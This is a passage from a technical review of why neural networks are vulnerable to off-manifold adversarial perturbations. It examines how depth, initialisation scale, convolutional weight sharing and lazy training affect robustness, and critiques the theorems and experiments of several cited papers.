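The pictured result agrees with the theory, but it covers only three small networks and provides very little evidence about realistic ones. The data have only one off-manifold dimension, and the theory depends on having many. At $\ell = 1$, the two-layer bounds on the gradient can fail with probability up to $e^{-1/16}$, or 94%. Melamed and colleagues also divided all five layers by 3 at once and used a larger step size in that run, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the first layer from that of the others. They conclude only that their results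 "might be extended" to deeper networks.

### Random deep networks

Deeper random networks are also fragile, within limits. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) consider networks with a fixed number of layers whose widths are not too different. They prove that, at any given input $x$, a step of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ along the gradient very probably changes the sign of the output. The constant in front of this length grows exponentially with depth, so the guarantee weakens as layers are added.

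Their proof shows that the network is almost linear near $x$. Unlike the simpler argument in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), it allows neurons to switch on or off as the input moves away from $x$, and bounds how much this can change the gradient. The narrowest layer up to a given depth matters most, because it limits how many directions a small region of inputs can occupy beyond that depth.

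The proof requires extremely wide layers. The narrowest layer must be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest one, where the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. Even with one hidden layer and the unspecified constant set to 1, this requires more than $10^{700}$ neurons. The theorem explains why random deep networks should be fragile in the limit, but it does not apply to any network that could be built.

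Bartlett and colleagues do not consider off-manifold directions separately, but a symmetry argument covers them for random networks. The gradient of a random network is equally likely to point in any direction, so about $\ell/d$ of its squared length lies off any flat subspace chosen in advance. For MNIST projected onto 32 dimensions, this share is 96%. Trained networks lack this symmetry, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour.

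They also prove that extreme depth removes the fragility. If the number of layers is at least $d^3$ and the layers are wide enough, then with probability at least 0.9 the output of a random network is almost the same for all inputs of equal length, so no perturbation changes its sign. For MNIST, this requires about 482 million layers. The outputs become similar because random ReLU layers gradually reduce the angle between inputs. Two inputs at right angles are about 71 degrees apart after one layer and 29 degrees apart after ten.

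Such a network has no boundary, but dividing its output by its gradient would still put one about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ away. This is because, according to Dirksen and colleagues, the gradient of a wide random network at a given point does not shrink with depth. The function is nearly flat overall but has fine ripples with steep sides, and the gradient measures the steepness of a ripple. This case is far from practice, but it shows that the gradient estimate becomes less reliable as depth increases. Measuring distances with an attack is therefore more important for deep networks than for two-layer ones.

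### Depth and the choice of initialisation

For networks of ordinary depth, the effect of adding layers depends on how large the initial weights are. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied this for lazy training. They measured the average first-order change in output when the input moves in a random direction within a ball of given radius. They compared He initialisation with LeCun initialisation, whose weights have standard deviation $\sqrt{1/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{2/n}$.

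Under LeCun initialisation, their upper bound on this sensitivity contains the factor

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)^{L-2},$$

so in very wide networks it is 16 times smaller at ten layers than at two. Under He initialisation this factor is absent. The bound then hardly depends on depth if the network is wide enough, and otherwise grows like $L^{3/2}$. In their experiments on MNIST, with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384, sensitivity rose with depth under He initialisation and fell with depth under LeCun initialisation.

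Upper bounds alone would be poor evidence here, because they depend on the proof as well as the network. For a network with ten layers of width 16,384 and ten outputs, under a third common initialisation, an earlier bound by Huang and colleagues comes to about 740,000, ignoring constants, while the bound by Zhu and colleagues comes to about 1. The experiments, however, show that the direction of the trend is real.

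Lower sensitivity does not necessarily mean greater robustness. Each ReLU layer with LeCun weights shrinks a typical signal by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which reduces an untrained network's output as much as its gradient. Without biases, switching from He to LeCun weights multiplies the whole function by a constant, so the decision boundary does not move. The apparent benefit of depth before training is therefore only a change of scale.

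After training, there could be a real benefit. The outputs have to become large enough to fit the labels, and if the later layers stay close to their small initial values, as in lazy training, they pass on less of the frozen off-manifold component. If the later layers grow to fit the data, as in the deep linear case, they amplify that component again and most of the benefit disappears.

Zhu and colleagues do not report distances to the boundary, so we cannot tell from their results which of these happened. They also did not restrict the perturbations to off-manifold directions, although random directions in MNIST's 784 dimensions are mostly off-manifold. A direct test would train networks of different depths to the same margin, shrink the weights of the first layer and the later layers separately, and measure how large an off-manifold perturbation must be to change the classification. If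 the linear calculation is a good guide to networks that learn features, shrinking the first layer's weights alone should help about as much as shrinking the weights of every layer.

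## Whether the explanation extends to convolutional networks

The frozen-weight argument largely fails for convolutional filters, because the image patches are small enough for training to change the filter weights in every direction. Random initial weights can still remain in the fully connected layers that often follow the filters. Measurements on image networks suggest that most of their off-manifold weakness develops during training, but one experiment, with grey borders around digits, points to a larger role for leftover initial weights.

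### What weight sharing changes

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image. A typical filter for colour images covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights. Its output at each position is the inner product of those weights with the patch of image beneath it. If $x_{j,p}$ is the patch of training image $j$ at position $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the filter is

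$$\sum_j\sum_p s_{j,p}\,x_{j,p},$$

where the number $s_{j,p}$ depends on the rest of the network. Each update is therefore a combination of patches, not of whole images, and a direction in the filter stays frozen only if no patch of any training image has a component along it.

A CIFAR-10 image contains 900 complete 3 × 3 patches, and 27 linearly independent ones are enough to span every direction in patch space. A single photograph with some texture and colour probably contains 27 such patches.

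Weight sharing can make a convolutional network sensitive to input directions in which the training data do not vary. Suppose an image is a ring of four pixels, the filter covers two neighbouring pixels, and every training image is a multiple of (1, 0, 0, 0). The data lie on a line, so three of the four input directions are unused. But the patches include multiples of both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so training can change both filter weights. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so if an attacker changes the third pixel, which was zero in every training image, the filter responds exactly as it learned to respond to the first.

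Some filter directions are still thinner than others. If neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of their sum is 39 times that of their difference. For pixels with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard deviation along the difference direction is 0.056. In the linear regression model, 10,000 steps of size 0.1 would reduce an initial weight in that direction to about 4% of its value. Whole MNIST images have far thinner directions than this.

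### Where random weights can survive

The same reasoning applies to every later layer, with the layer's own inputs in place of the image. Many convolutional networks end in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each filter at each position. Suppose one corner of the image is black in every training example. The filters then give constant outputs there, so gradient descent moves the corner's weights in the first fully connected layer along only one fixed direction, or not at all if those outputs are zero. An attacker who brightens a corner pixel changes the filter outputs, and the change passes through weights that are still largely random.

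This cannot happen in networks that average each filter's output over all positions before the final layer, as ResNets do, because they have no weights tied to a particular corner.

The leftover-weights view therefore implies that smaller initial weights should improve off-manifold robustness more in the first fully connected layer than in the filters, where they should have little effect. In a network without position-specific weights, hardly any of the weakness should come from weights that training never changed. These predictions are deduced from the fully connected case and have not been proved.

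The view also implies that perturbations should carry over only weakly from one network to another, because untrained components from two random starts are independent. In the 752 off-manifold directions of the MNIST example, the cosine of the angle between two such random vectors is typically about 0.04, so a perturbation designed for one network would have only about 4% of its effect on the other. Yet *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* lists as its main open problem that perturbations often carry over between networks with different initial weights, architectures and training examples. The shared part of the weakness must come from the data or the architecture, though each network could also have a separate random weakness.

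### How far attacks on image networks leave the data

Stutz and colleagues found perturbations almost perpendicular to the manifold when they attacked networks with three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. They got similar results with fully connected networks and with two deeper convolutional designs, so convolution does not remove the effect. As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, on-manifold attacks became less successful, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. Extra examples on the manifold evidently did little to constrain these networks off it.

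Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, measured the direction of the gradient in larger networks. They used the leading principal components of the training images as a stand-in for the manifold and calculated how much of the squared gradient lay within them. They called the rest gradient leaking. On CIFAR-10 they tested DenseNet and Wide-ResNet, two deep convolutional designs:

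| Principal directions | Share of image variance | Share of squared gradient, DenseNet | Same, Wide-ResNet | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 96.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| 301–800 | 2.6% | 23.3% | 29.6% | 16.3% |
| 801–3,072 | 0.6% | 72.7% | 64.8% | 74.0% |

Most of the gradient lies outside the main directions of the data, as would most of any random vector. Compared with a random vector, the gradient has a smaller share in the 300 directions where the data vary most and a larger share in the next 500. Its share is also slightly smaller in the 2,272 directions where the data vary least, which is where frozen weights would have the most influence. Networks that have learned to use small but real variation in the images would produce this pattern.

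The comparison with chance matters even more for the ImageNet results. In four ordinarily trained networks, between 1.1% and 2.1% of the squared gradient lay in the first 400 principal directions, and between 33% and 63% in the first 6,351. With 150,528 input values, a random direction would average 0.3% in the first 400 and 4.2% in the first 6,351. The networks' gradients therefore point off the main directions of the data, but much less than random ones would.

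Li and colleagues also compared eight ImageNet networks, four of them built or trained to be robust. The square root of the gradient share in the first 400 directions predicted the length of the smallest perturbation they found, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. This is weaker evidence than the $R^2$ suggests, because two adversarially trained networks had by far the largest values of both quantities. One of the robust networks had a smaller share than three of the ordinary ones but needed perturbations about twice as long. With 6,351 directions instead of 400, the $R^2$ fell to 0.32.

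On CIFAR-10, leaking was severe before training, fell to its lowest level after the first epoch, and then grew over the remaining epochs. Frozen weights could explain the early drop, since training adds on-manifold weights to a fixed random part. But the fixed part's share should keep shrinking as the trained part grows, so frozen weights cannot explain the later rise. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks first learn to classify images by their large-scale features and later learn small-scale features that also predict the label.

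### Training on flattened images

Li and colleagues tested a remedy that also happens to separate the two explanations. Before training, they projected every image onto its first 800 or 300 principal directions. In a second version they also added random noise in the next ten directions, with ten times the original standard deviation, so that those directions could not help to predict the label. The test images were unmodified. The results for DenseNet were:

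| Training | Test error | Squared gradient outside the first 800 directions | Mean L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 73% | 0.090 |
| Projected to 800 | 7.0% | 18% | 0.160 |
| Projected to 800, with noise | 8.8% | 1% | 0.208 |
| Projected to 300 | 11.7% | 3% | 0.256 |
| Projected to 300, with noise | 16.5% | 1% | 0.308 |
| TRADES | 21.2% | 36% | 0.664 |

Projecting the training data onto 800 directions leaves it with no component in the other 2,272. In a fully connected network, plain gradient descent would leave the first-layer weights in those directions at their initial values. If these untrained weights caused most of the network's adversarial vulnerability, projection should not help much, because it removes only what the network could have learned in those directions.

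Instead, most of the off-subspace gradient disappeared. The part outside the first 800 directions fell from about 0.21 to 0.05, while the part inside fell only from 0.13 to 0.11. These are rough estimates made by combining the average gradient norms with the average shares. Wide-ResNet changed similarly. If the remaining 0.05 indicates what initialisation contributes, then about three quarters of the original off-subspace gradient was learned. These figures describe particular training recipes, and a recipe without weight decay could leave more of the initial weights in place.

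The effect of the noise supports the patch argument. In a fully connected first layer, noise in ten directions would let plain gradient descent change the weights in only those ten directions. In the convolutional network, the off-subspace gradient fell again, from about 0.05 to 0.015, and Li and colleagues found that it shrank along other thin directions as well as the ten with noise. They suggest this happens because a filter that learns not to respond to one pattern also stops responding to similar ones, such as those with a similar spatial frequency.

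TRADES, a form of adversarial training, gave by far the most robust network in the comparison even though over a third of its squared gradient lay outside the first 800 directions. An on-manifold gradient is therefore not sufficient for robustness. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because their method does not address on-manifold weakness, or because principal components only roughly approximate the manifold.

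### Weakness along the data

An attacker restricted to the manifold usually has far fewer directions to choose from, which makes on-manifold attacks look weak. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed this imbalance by giving on-manifold and off-manifold attacks 500 directions each. They attacked a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with L2 perturbations restricted to the directions in which images of the given class vary most (on-manifold) or least (off-manifold).

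The network classified 92% of unaltered images correctly. Attacks along the 500 widest directions reduced this to 12%, attacks along the 500 thinnest to 22%, and unrestricted attacks to 5%. The network was therefore vulnerable in both groups of directions, and somewhat more so in the widest, where the data varies most. This is compatible with the gradient measurements, because the widest 500 directions include many of the moderately thin ones in which the gradient is larger.

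The result counts against the idea that a lack of data makes a direction weak. But the drop to 22% is still large, so the weakness in the thinnest directions still needs explaining. The top 500 directions are also a broad definition of the manifold, since moving an image along them may not produce another natural image.

Xiao and colleagues also ran attacks through generative models, changing an image's latent code instead of its pixels. On CIFAR-10 these reduced a ResNet's accuracy to 3.4%, compared with 5.4% for an ordinary PGD attack, but on MNIST and ImageNet the ordinary attack was stronger. The comparison has little value because the generative attacks had no limit on how much they could change the pixels. The results are more useful as evidence that on-manifold weakness is a separate problem. An MNIST network trained to withstand PGD attacks classified 95.5% of images correctly under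 those attacks but only 15.5% under the generative ones.

### Grey borders and higher resolution

Haldar and colleagues increased the dimension gap of MNIST without changing the digits by surrounding each image with a grey border $b$ pixels wide. This raises the input dimension from 784 to $(28+2b)^2$, or 1,156 for a three-pixel border. The border is the same in every image, so the distances between images do not change. They trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

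As the borders widened, the L2 perturbation needed to reduce accuracy to a given low level shrank, then levelled off. The L-infinity perturbation also shrank. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under L-infinity attacks showed the same pattern. Haldar and colleagues take these results as support for their theory, but their proposed mechanism does not readily account for them. The mechanism requires off-manifold shifts that differ between clusters, and the same border on every image adds no such shift.

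Leftover weights are a better candidate. Where a filter covers only border pixels, its output is constant, so the weights from those positions to a given neuron in the next layer all receive the same gradient. Adam, the optimiser used in training, then gives these weights identical updates, so the random differences between them survive training. An attacker can exploit those differences by altering border pixels unevenly.

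This explanation also predicts that the effect levels off as the border widens. Under standard initialisation, the variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its layer, so the sum of the squares of the random weights attached to the border is roughly proportional to the border's share of the image. That share is 32% for a three-pixel border and 75% for a 14-pixel one, and it cannot exceed 100%.

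A learned weakness could also contribute. The border's overall brightness acts as an extra bias, and training can change the network's response to it, as it did for the plane that did not pass through the origin. Attacking the border pixels while keeping their average brightness fixed would help separate the two effects. Changing the initial scale of the fully connected layer would also help, but Haldar and colleagues varied the initial scale only in their two-layer simulation.

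In another experiment, ResNet-18 networks, which are convolutional and have 18 layers, were trained to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet pictures of 64, 128 or 320 pixels a side. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained on larger pictures lost more accuracy under L-infinity attacks of up to 16/255 per pixel. The dimension gap was again larger for the larger pictures.

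The attack budget confounds the resolution experiment, because a limit of 16/255 on each pixel allows an L2 change of about 7 in a 64×64 image and about 35 in a 320×320 image. Haldar and colleagues do not report an L2 version of the experiment, so it cannot show whether the network's off-manifold gradient grew or the attacker only had a larger L2 budget.

L2 is not necessarily the fairer measure, because enlarging a picture by copying pixels multiplies the L2 size of any perturbation but leaves its L-infinity size unchanged. A fixed L-infinity limit is therefore a reasonable way to test whether equally visible changes become more harmful in larger pictures. Under that limit, an attacker at 320 pixels can make every change available at 64 pixels, and also finer ones that the smaller picture cannot contain.

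### Growth with the square root of the input dimension

Random convolutional networks show the same dependence on the choice of norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proved that the effect of a small L-infinity attack on an untrained network grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, almost regardless of architecture. The reason can be seen in a single neuron with $d$ inputs, whose initial weights have a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$. An attacker who changes every input by $\epsilon$, each in the harmful direction, changes the output by about $\epsilon\times d\times1/\sqrt d=\epsilon\sqrt d$.

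For a whole network, the proof adds up the contributions of all paths from the inputs to an output. Under He initialisation, each path's expected contribution to the squared gradient is the product of $1/n$ over its neurons, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each neuron. This product is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the output follows that path. The walk must end at some input, so the probabilities add up to 1. The expected squared L2 norm of the gradient is therefore 1, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the filters.

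The theorem assumes that each ReLU is active half the time, independently of the weights. It covers convolutional and fully connected layers in any order, but not the shortcut connections of a ResNet. Layers that average neighbouring values are an exception, because they reduce the gradient.

Because the L2 norm of the gradient does not depend on $d$, the growth comes entirely from the attack budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the permitted L2 change grow like $\sqrt d$ because the length of an image grows at the same rate. This agrees with the earlier theorems on random networks, which put the boundary about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ from the input. If $\|x\|$ grows like $\sqrt d$, that distance stays constant while the attacker's budget increases.

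Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates, which determines the effect of a small L-infinity attack, still grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$ after training. Stronger regularisation weakened this dependence.

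Despite this result, the design of the networks makes it unlikely that the filters kept their initial weights. At 256 pixels a side, the enlarged images occupy at most 3,072 of 196,608 dimensions, so at least 193,536 whole-image directions contain no data. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues spread out the filters in proportion to the enlargement, so that each covered a similar part of the picture at every size. The filters therefore received nearly the same patches as on the original images, and training could change them in the same directions.

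They also found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and that this gap widened during training and with image size. They suggest that away from the training points, networks may return to gradients like those they had at initialisation. This is at most weak evidence for the leftover-weights explanation, because ordinary test images are not off-manifold. Another problem is that they measured the gradient of the loss, which is small wherever the network is confident and correct. When the network gives the right class a probability of 0.5, the loss gradient can be 500 times as large as at a probability of 0.999, even if the gradients of the outputs are identical. Overconfident mistakes on test images could therefore produce much of the gap.

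### Weaknesses that come from convolution itself

A convolutional network's architecture can also make it fragile off the manifold. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Ge, Singla and colleagues, 2021) studies networks whose output stays the same when the image shifts horizontally or vertically. Its simplest case has one training image per class, a white dot or a black dot on a grey background.

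Let the dot's pixel be 1 or −1 and all the others 0. A linear classifier that looks only at that pixel has its boundary at a distance of 1 from each image. A shift-invariant linear classifier must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the sum of the pixels. Its boundary is at a distance of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.036 for an MNIST-sized image ($d = 784$). An attacker can reach it from the white dot by darkening every pixel by 1/784.

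This attack is almost entirely off-manifold, with only 3.6% of the perturbation's length parallel to the line through the two images. But training determines the classifier's only adjustable weight, so neither the initial scale nor the length of training moves the boundary. Ge and colleagues proved the same result for very wide networks on these two images, and found that shift invariance also reduced robustness on real data sets with realistic architectures.

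Small filters may also make networks sensitive to fine detail. A filter that covers only a few pixels responds to a broad band of spatial frequencies. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) argues that this biases networks towards high-frequency features. Photographs have little variance at high frequencies, so these features lie mostly in the thin directions of the data. Larger filters, or architectures without convolution, reduced the high-frequency content of the attacks but not the networks' overall susceptibility. Convolution therefore seems to affect which off-manifold directions are vulnerable more than whether any are.

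## Whether smaller initial weights make networks more robust

When the data are perfectly flat, smaller initial weights make networks more robust off the manifold. The benefit is much less certain when the off-manifold directions carry information about the labels, because training builds up weights in those directions regardless of their initial size.

### Shrinking only the first layer

If untrained weights cause the weakness, shrinking the first layer's initial weights should be enough, since only that layer acts directly on the input. Melamed and colleagues tested this on three-layer networks. They divided the first layer's standard initial weights by a factor that varied between networks, and left the other layers' initial weights unchanged. After training, they ran PGD attacks on 200 random points, with perturbations restricted to the data subspace, restricted to directions orthogonal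 to it, and unrestricted.

The experiments used random points from a 28-dimensional sphere and MNIST images projected onto 32 principal directions, both in 784-dimensional space. On both data sets, the distance to the decision boundary under off-manifold and unrestricted attacks increased as the initial weights got smaller, while the distance within the data subspace hardly changed.

The on-manifold result rules out the possibility that smaller weights made the network smoother in every direction. Larger outputs are an unlikely explanation. They could in principle produce the same pattern, since they move the boundary farther away in off-manifold directions without moving it within the data, but a network that starts with smaller weights usually has smaller outputs after the same amount of training.

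The on-manifold distance also limits the overall benefit. If the output is roughly linear near a point, the three distances satisfy

$$\frac{1}{D^2} = \frac{1}{D_{\text{on}}^2} + \frac{1}{D_{\text{off}}^2},$$

where $D$ is the distance under an unrestricted attack. Suppose the boundary is 3 away within the data subspace and 1.4 away off it, so that an unrestricted attack needs a step of 1.27. If dividing the first layer by 10 raises the off-manifold distance to 14, the unrestricted distance rises to 2.93. Dividing by another 10 brings it only to 3.00, because the attacker can always move within the data subspace instead.

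Two smaller experiments by Melamed and colleagues suggest that the result depends on more than the first layer's scale. Both used two-layer networks and 25 points on a flat grid in three dimensions. In one, the grid passed through the origin, and dividing PyTorch's default initial weights by 3 made the decision boundary almost perpendicular to the grid. In the other, the grid was at height 0.5, and reducing the standard deviation of the initial first-layer weights from 0.58 to 0.17 again moved the boundary away from the data, but the effect was weaker.

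Melamed and colleagues chose the second setup to make the effect smaller and easier to draw. It had 4,000 neurons with initial output weights of ±1. These weights are 63 times the $\pm1/\sqrt m$ used in the theory, which strengthens the random off-manifold gradient by the same factor. The raised grid also lets training change the vertical weights, so some of the remaining weakness may be learned.

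### Why a simulation found little benefit

Haldar and colleagues repeated their cluster simulation with initial weights at 1% of their usual size. They report that robustness improved only slightly and that the networks remained about as vulnerable to off-manifold attacks as before. They conclude that the dimension gap harms robustness regardless of initialisation.

In Haldar and colleagues' data, unlike those of Melamed and colleagues, each cluster has its own shift off the subspace, which helps to identify the label. The network can therefore learn some off-manifold weights, but others can stay untrained. With $k$ clusters and one shift per cluster, the data span at most $r + k$ dimensions, and plain gradient descent, which they used, leaves the weights in all other directions at their initial values.

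The off-manifold gradient then has a random part, which shrinks with the initial weights, and a learned part, which does not. Under the formula for converged weights, the length of the learned part is about the length of the on-manifold gradient times the shift length, divided by $\sqrt r$. The table shows the resulting off-manifold distance when $r = 100$, the output and the on-manifold gradient are both 1, and the random part has length 1 at the usual initialisation scale.

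| Shift length | Usual initial weights | One tenth | One hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat data) | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On flat data, the distance keeps growing as the initial weights shrink. With shifts of length 10, making the initial weights 100 times smaller increases the distance by a factor of only 1.4, which would count as a slight improvement. The two experiments are therefore compatible if most of the weakness in the simulation was learned.

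This explanation works less well for shifts of length 1, which Haldar and colleagues also used in their main simulation. For these shifts, smaller initial weights should increase the off-manifold distance about tenfold. If the improvement was also slight here, either something else kept the networks fragile or the learned weights were larger than the formula implies.

A difference in training may explain a little of the disagreement. Haldar and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so networks with smaller initial weights probably ended with smaller outputs, but Melamed and colleagues trained to a fixed margin in their small experiments. Repeating the simulation with shifts of length 0, 1 and 10, and training every network to the same margin, would show how much of the weakness is random and how much is learned.

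### Comparisons between initialisation methods

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, found much larger effects in a broader set of experiments. They mainly studied graph neural networks, which classify each item in a graph using its own features and those of its neighbours. In their main data sets, Cora and CiteSeer, the items are scientific papers and the links are citations. The attacks added or removed links, with the maximum number of changes set at between 10% and 40% of the original number of links.

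When the initial weights came from a normal distribution, a larger variance made the attacks more successful. When the attack could change 30% or 40% of the links, its success rate varied by 5 to 15 percentage points across the variances tested. Scaling up uniform or orthogonal initial weights had a similar effect. These results support smaller initial weights in general, but they do not test the explanation from untrained components, because changing a link is not a step off a data manifold.

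Their experiment on MNIST is closer to that question. They trained ordinary neural networks with four initialisation methods (orthogonal, uniform, Kaiming and Xavier) and attacked them with PGD. The networks had similar accuracy on unaltered images, but at an attack budget of 0.1, the best and worst differed by about 60 percentage points.

A gap that large shows that initialisation can greatly affect robustness even when test accuracy does not reveal the effect. The methods differ in both the scale and the shape of their weight distributions, so the gap does not show how much of the effect comes from scale. Uniform weights between −1 and 1, for example, have a standard deviation of 0.58, about 16 times the standard scale for MNIST.

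Ennadir and colleagues also did not separate on-manifold from off-manifold attacks. Weights left over from initialisation are a plausible cause of the link between initial weight size and robustness, since some MNIST pixels are black in every training image and an attacker can brighten them. Restricting the attack to those pixels would be a simple test.

They support their experiments with a bound on how far an attack can change the output. For a network with $L$ layers after $t$ epochs of training, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by at most

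$$\|\delta\|\prod_{i=1}^{L}\left(2^t\,\|W_i(0)\| + 2^{t+1}\,\|W_i^*\|\right),$$

where $W_i(0)$ contains the initial weights of layer $i$ and $W_i^*$ the weights at the local minimum that training approaches. Ennadir and colleagues infer that smaller initial weights and fewer epochs make a network more robust.

The bound is far too loose to support either conclusion. After 100 epochs, $2^t$ is about $10^{30}$, so for three layers the bound exceeds $10^{90}$ times the length of the perturbation if the weight norms are around 1. Their graph networks trained for 300 epochs, which gives a factor of about $10^{90}$ for each layer. The initial weights also have a limited effect on the bound. If $W_i(0)$ and $W_i^*$ have equal norms, setting the initial weights to zero lowers each layer's factor by only a third.

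The factor of 2 arises because the proof bounds the growth of the weights as if the gradient pushed them away from the minimum at every step. Ennadir and colleagues note that $(1+\eta\kappa)^t$ can replace $2^t$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\kappa$ bounds the curvature of the loss. With $\eta\kappa = 0.01$, this factor is 2.7 after 100 steps, far smaller than $2^{100}$, but it reaches 20 after 300 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. Each step is one gradient update, so a single epoch of mini-batch training can include hundreds of steps.

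They also give a version for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction by at least some amount $\mu$. In that version, the contribution of the initial weights shrinks towards zero like $(1-\mu/\kappa)^t$. But on flat data the loss has no curvature in the untrained directions, so $\mu$ is zero, the factor stays at 1, and their contribution doesn't shrink.

Their measurements do not fully match the bound's prediction about training time either. On Cora and CiteSeer, accuracy under attack first rose with training and then fell. The bound only gets worse with training, so it cannot explain the rise.

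### Large initial weights and lazy training

Large initial weights are also a problem when the data are not flat, because they make lazy training more likely, in which the weights change little relative to their initial size. Suppose a two-layer network has 1,000 neurons, output weights of $\pm1/\sqrt{1000}$ and an input of length 10. If half the neurons are active, each weight vector has to move by at least about 0.006 to change the output by 1. At the standard scale for MNIST, the initial vectors have length 1, so this movement is 0.6% of their length. At the smaller scale $\beta = 1/(d\sqrt2)$, their length is 0.025 and the same movement is 25% of it.

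If the weights hardly move during training, the network remains about as fragile as a random one. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights. The inputs have length 1 and the initial weights have standard deviation 1, which is equivalent to the standard weight scale with inputs of length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. If no weight vector moves farther than a constant divided by $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of hidden neurons, a single step of length about $1/\sqrt d$ along the gradient very probably changes the sign of the output.

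The proof compares the size of the network's output with the length of its gradient with respect to the input. Weight changes this small alter the output by at most a constant, which is enough to fit the labels. The initial gradient has length of order $\sqrt d$, and training changes it by much less. Dividing the moderate output by the gradient's length gives a distance to the decision boundary of about $1/\sqrt d$. The rest of the proof shows that the gradient stays nearly the same over such a short step.

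The theorem holds simultaneously for all networks whose weights stay within this distance of their starting point. So no training method can avoid the problem without moving the weights farther, including adversarial training, which trains on attacked inputs. The result also holds for any positive multiple of such weights, so it depends on how far the weights move relative to their initial length.

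The theorem is of little use at realistic sizes because it requires the width to be at least $d^{2.4}$ and at most a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$. For MNIST, the lower limit is about 8.8 million neurons and the upper limit is about 140 times the unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, no width satisfies both conditions until $d$ reaches about 3 million.

Wang and colleagues ran experiments using MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1 at resolutions from 25 to 784 pixels. They stopped training as soon as any weight vector had moved farther than $C_0/\sqrt m$, but every network still had a test error below 1%. The perturbation needed to change a label shrank roughly like $1/\sqrt d$, as the theorem predicts, and grew as they raised $C_0$ from 10 to 40.

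The effect of $C_0$ fits the view that robustness requires the weights to move away from their random initial values. However, a higher limit also allows longer training and larger outputs, which would increase the distance to the boundary even if the random part of the gradient stayed the same.

A second experiment used adversarial training and limited how far the weights could move. For perturbations of length 0.2 on full-size images, the networks went from not robust at all to completely robust against PGD when the limit passed about $25/\sqrt m$. With $m = 1{,}000$ neurons, this is 0.79, or less than 3% of the initial length of a weight vector. So robust networks exist quite close to the random start, but ordinary training does not necessarily find them.

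These experiments do not distinguish on-manifold from off-manifold attacks, and the theorem makes no assumption about a manifold. The experiments and the theorem therefore give a separate reason to avoid large initial weights, which would apply even if the data varied in every direction.

### Layers frozen early in training

One recent result seems to point the other way. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, found that the first layers of image networks respond most consistently to clean and corrupted images early in training. Freezing those layers early and continuing to train the rest raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%. In a smaller network, freezing the first layers before any training also gave better results than ordinary training.

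If leftover random weights make networks fragile, keeping whole layers random should make them more fragile. But Yang and colleagues tested only natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and changes of contrast, not adversarial attacks. In $d$ dimensions, a random perturbation typically has only $1/\sqrt d$ of its length along the gradient, so on an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values it would have to be about 388 times as long as an adversarial one to change the output by the same amount. A network can therefore cope well with noise and still have a decision boundary very close to its data.

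### Feature learning and feature averaging

Smaller initial weights move a network out of lazy training and into feature learning, but the features that it learns can be fragile within the data's own directions. The reason appears in the first steps of training. While the outputs are close to zero, the logistic loss pulls equally on every training point, so a neuron with output weight $c_i$ moves in the direction

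$$c_i\sum_{j\,:\,w_i\cdot x_j>0} y_j\,x_j .$$

If the initial weights are small enough, the neuron's weight vector aligns with this direction before the outputs become large. Min, Mallada and Vidal analysed this phase in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*.

Suppose the data form four clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another, with positive labels for A and B and negative labels for C and D. A neuron that raises the output is initially active on A, B and C. Training pulls its weight vector towards A and B and away from C, until the neuron no longer responds to C. The weight vector ends up halfway between A and B, so the neuron responds equally to both. This is called feature averaging, because the neuron combines the features of several clusters instead of detecting one.

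The averaging makes the neuron easier to switch off. At a point in cluster A, an attacker can reduce the neuron's input by moving against A, against B, or against both at once, which requires the shortest step. Suppose the cluster centres have length 100. A neuron without a bias switches off after a step of length 100 if it detects only A, but after a step of length 20 if it averages 25 centres. Averaging $s$ centres divides the required step by $\sqrt s$.

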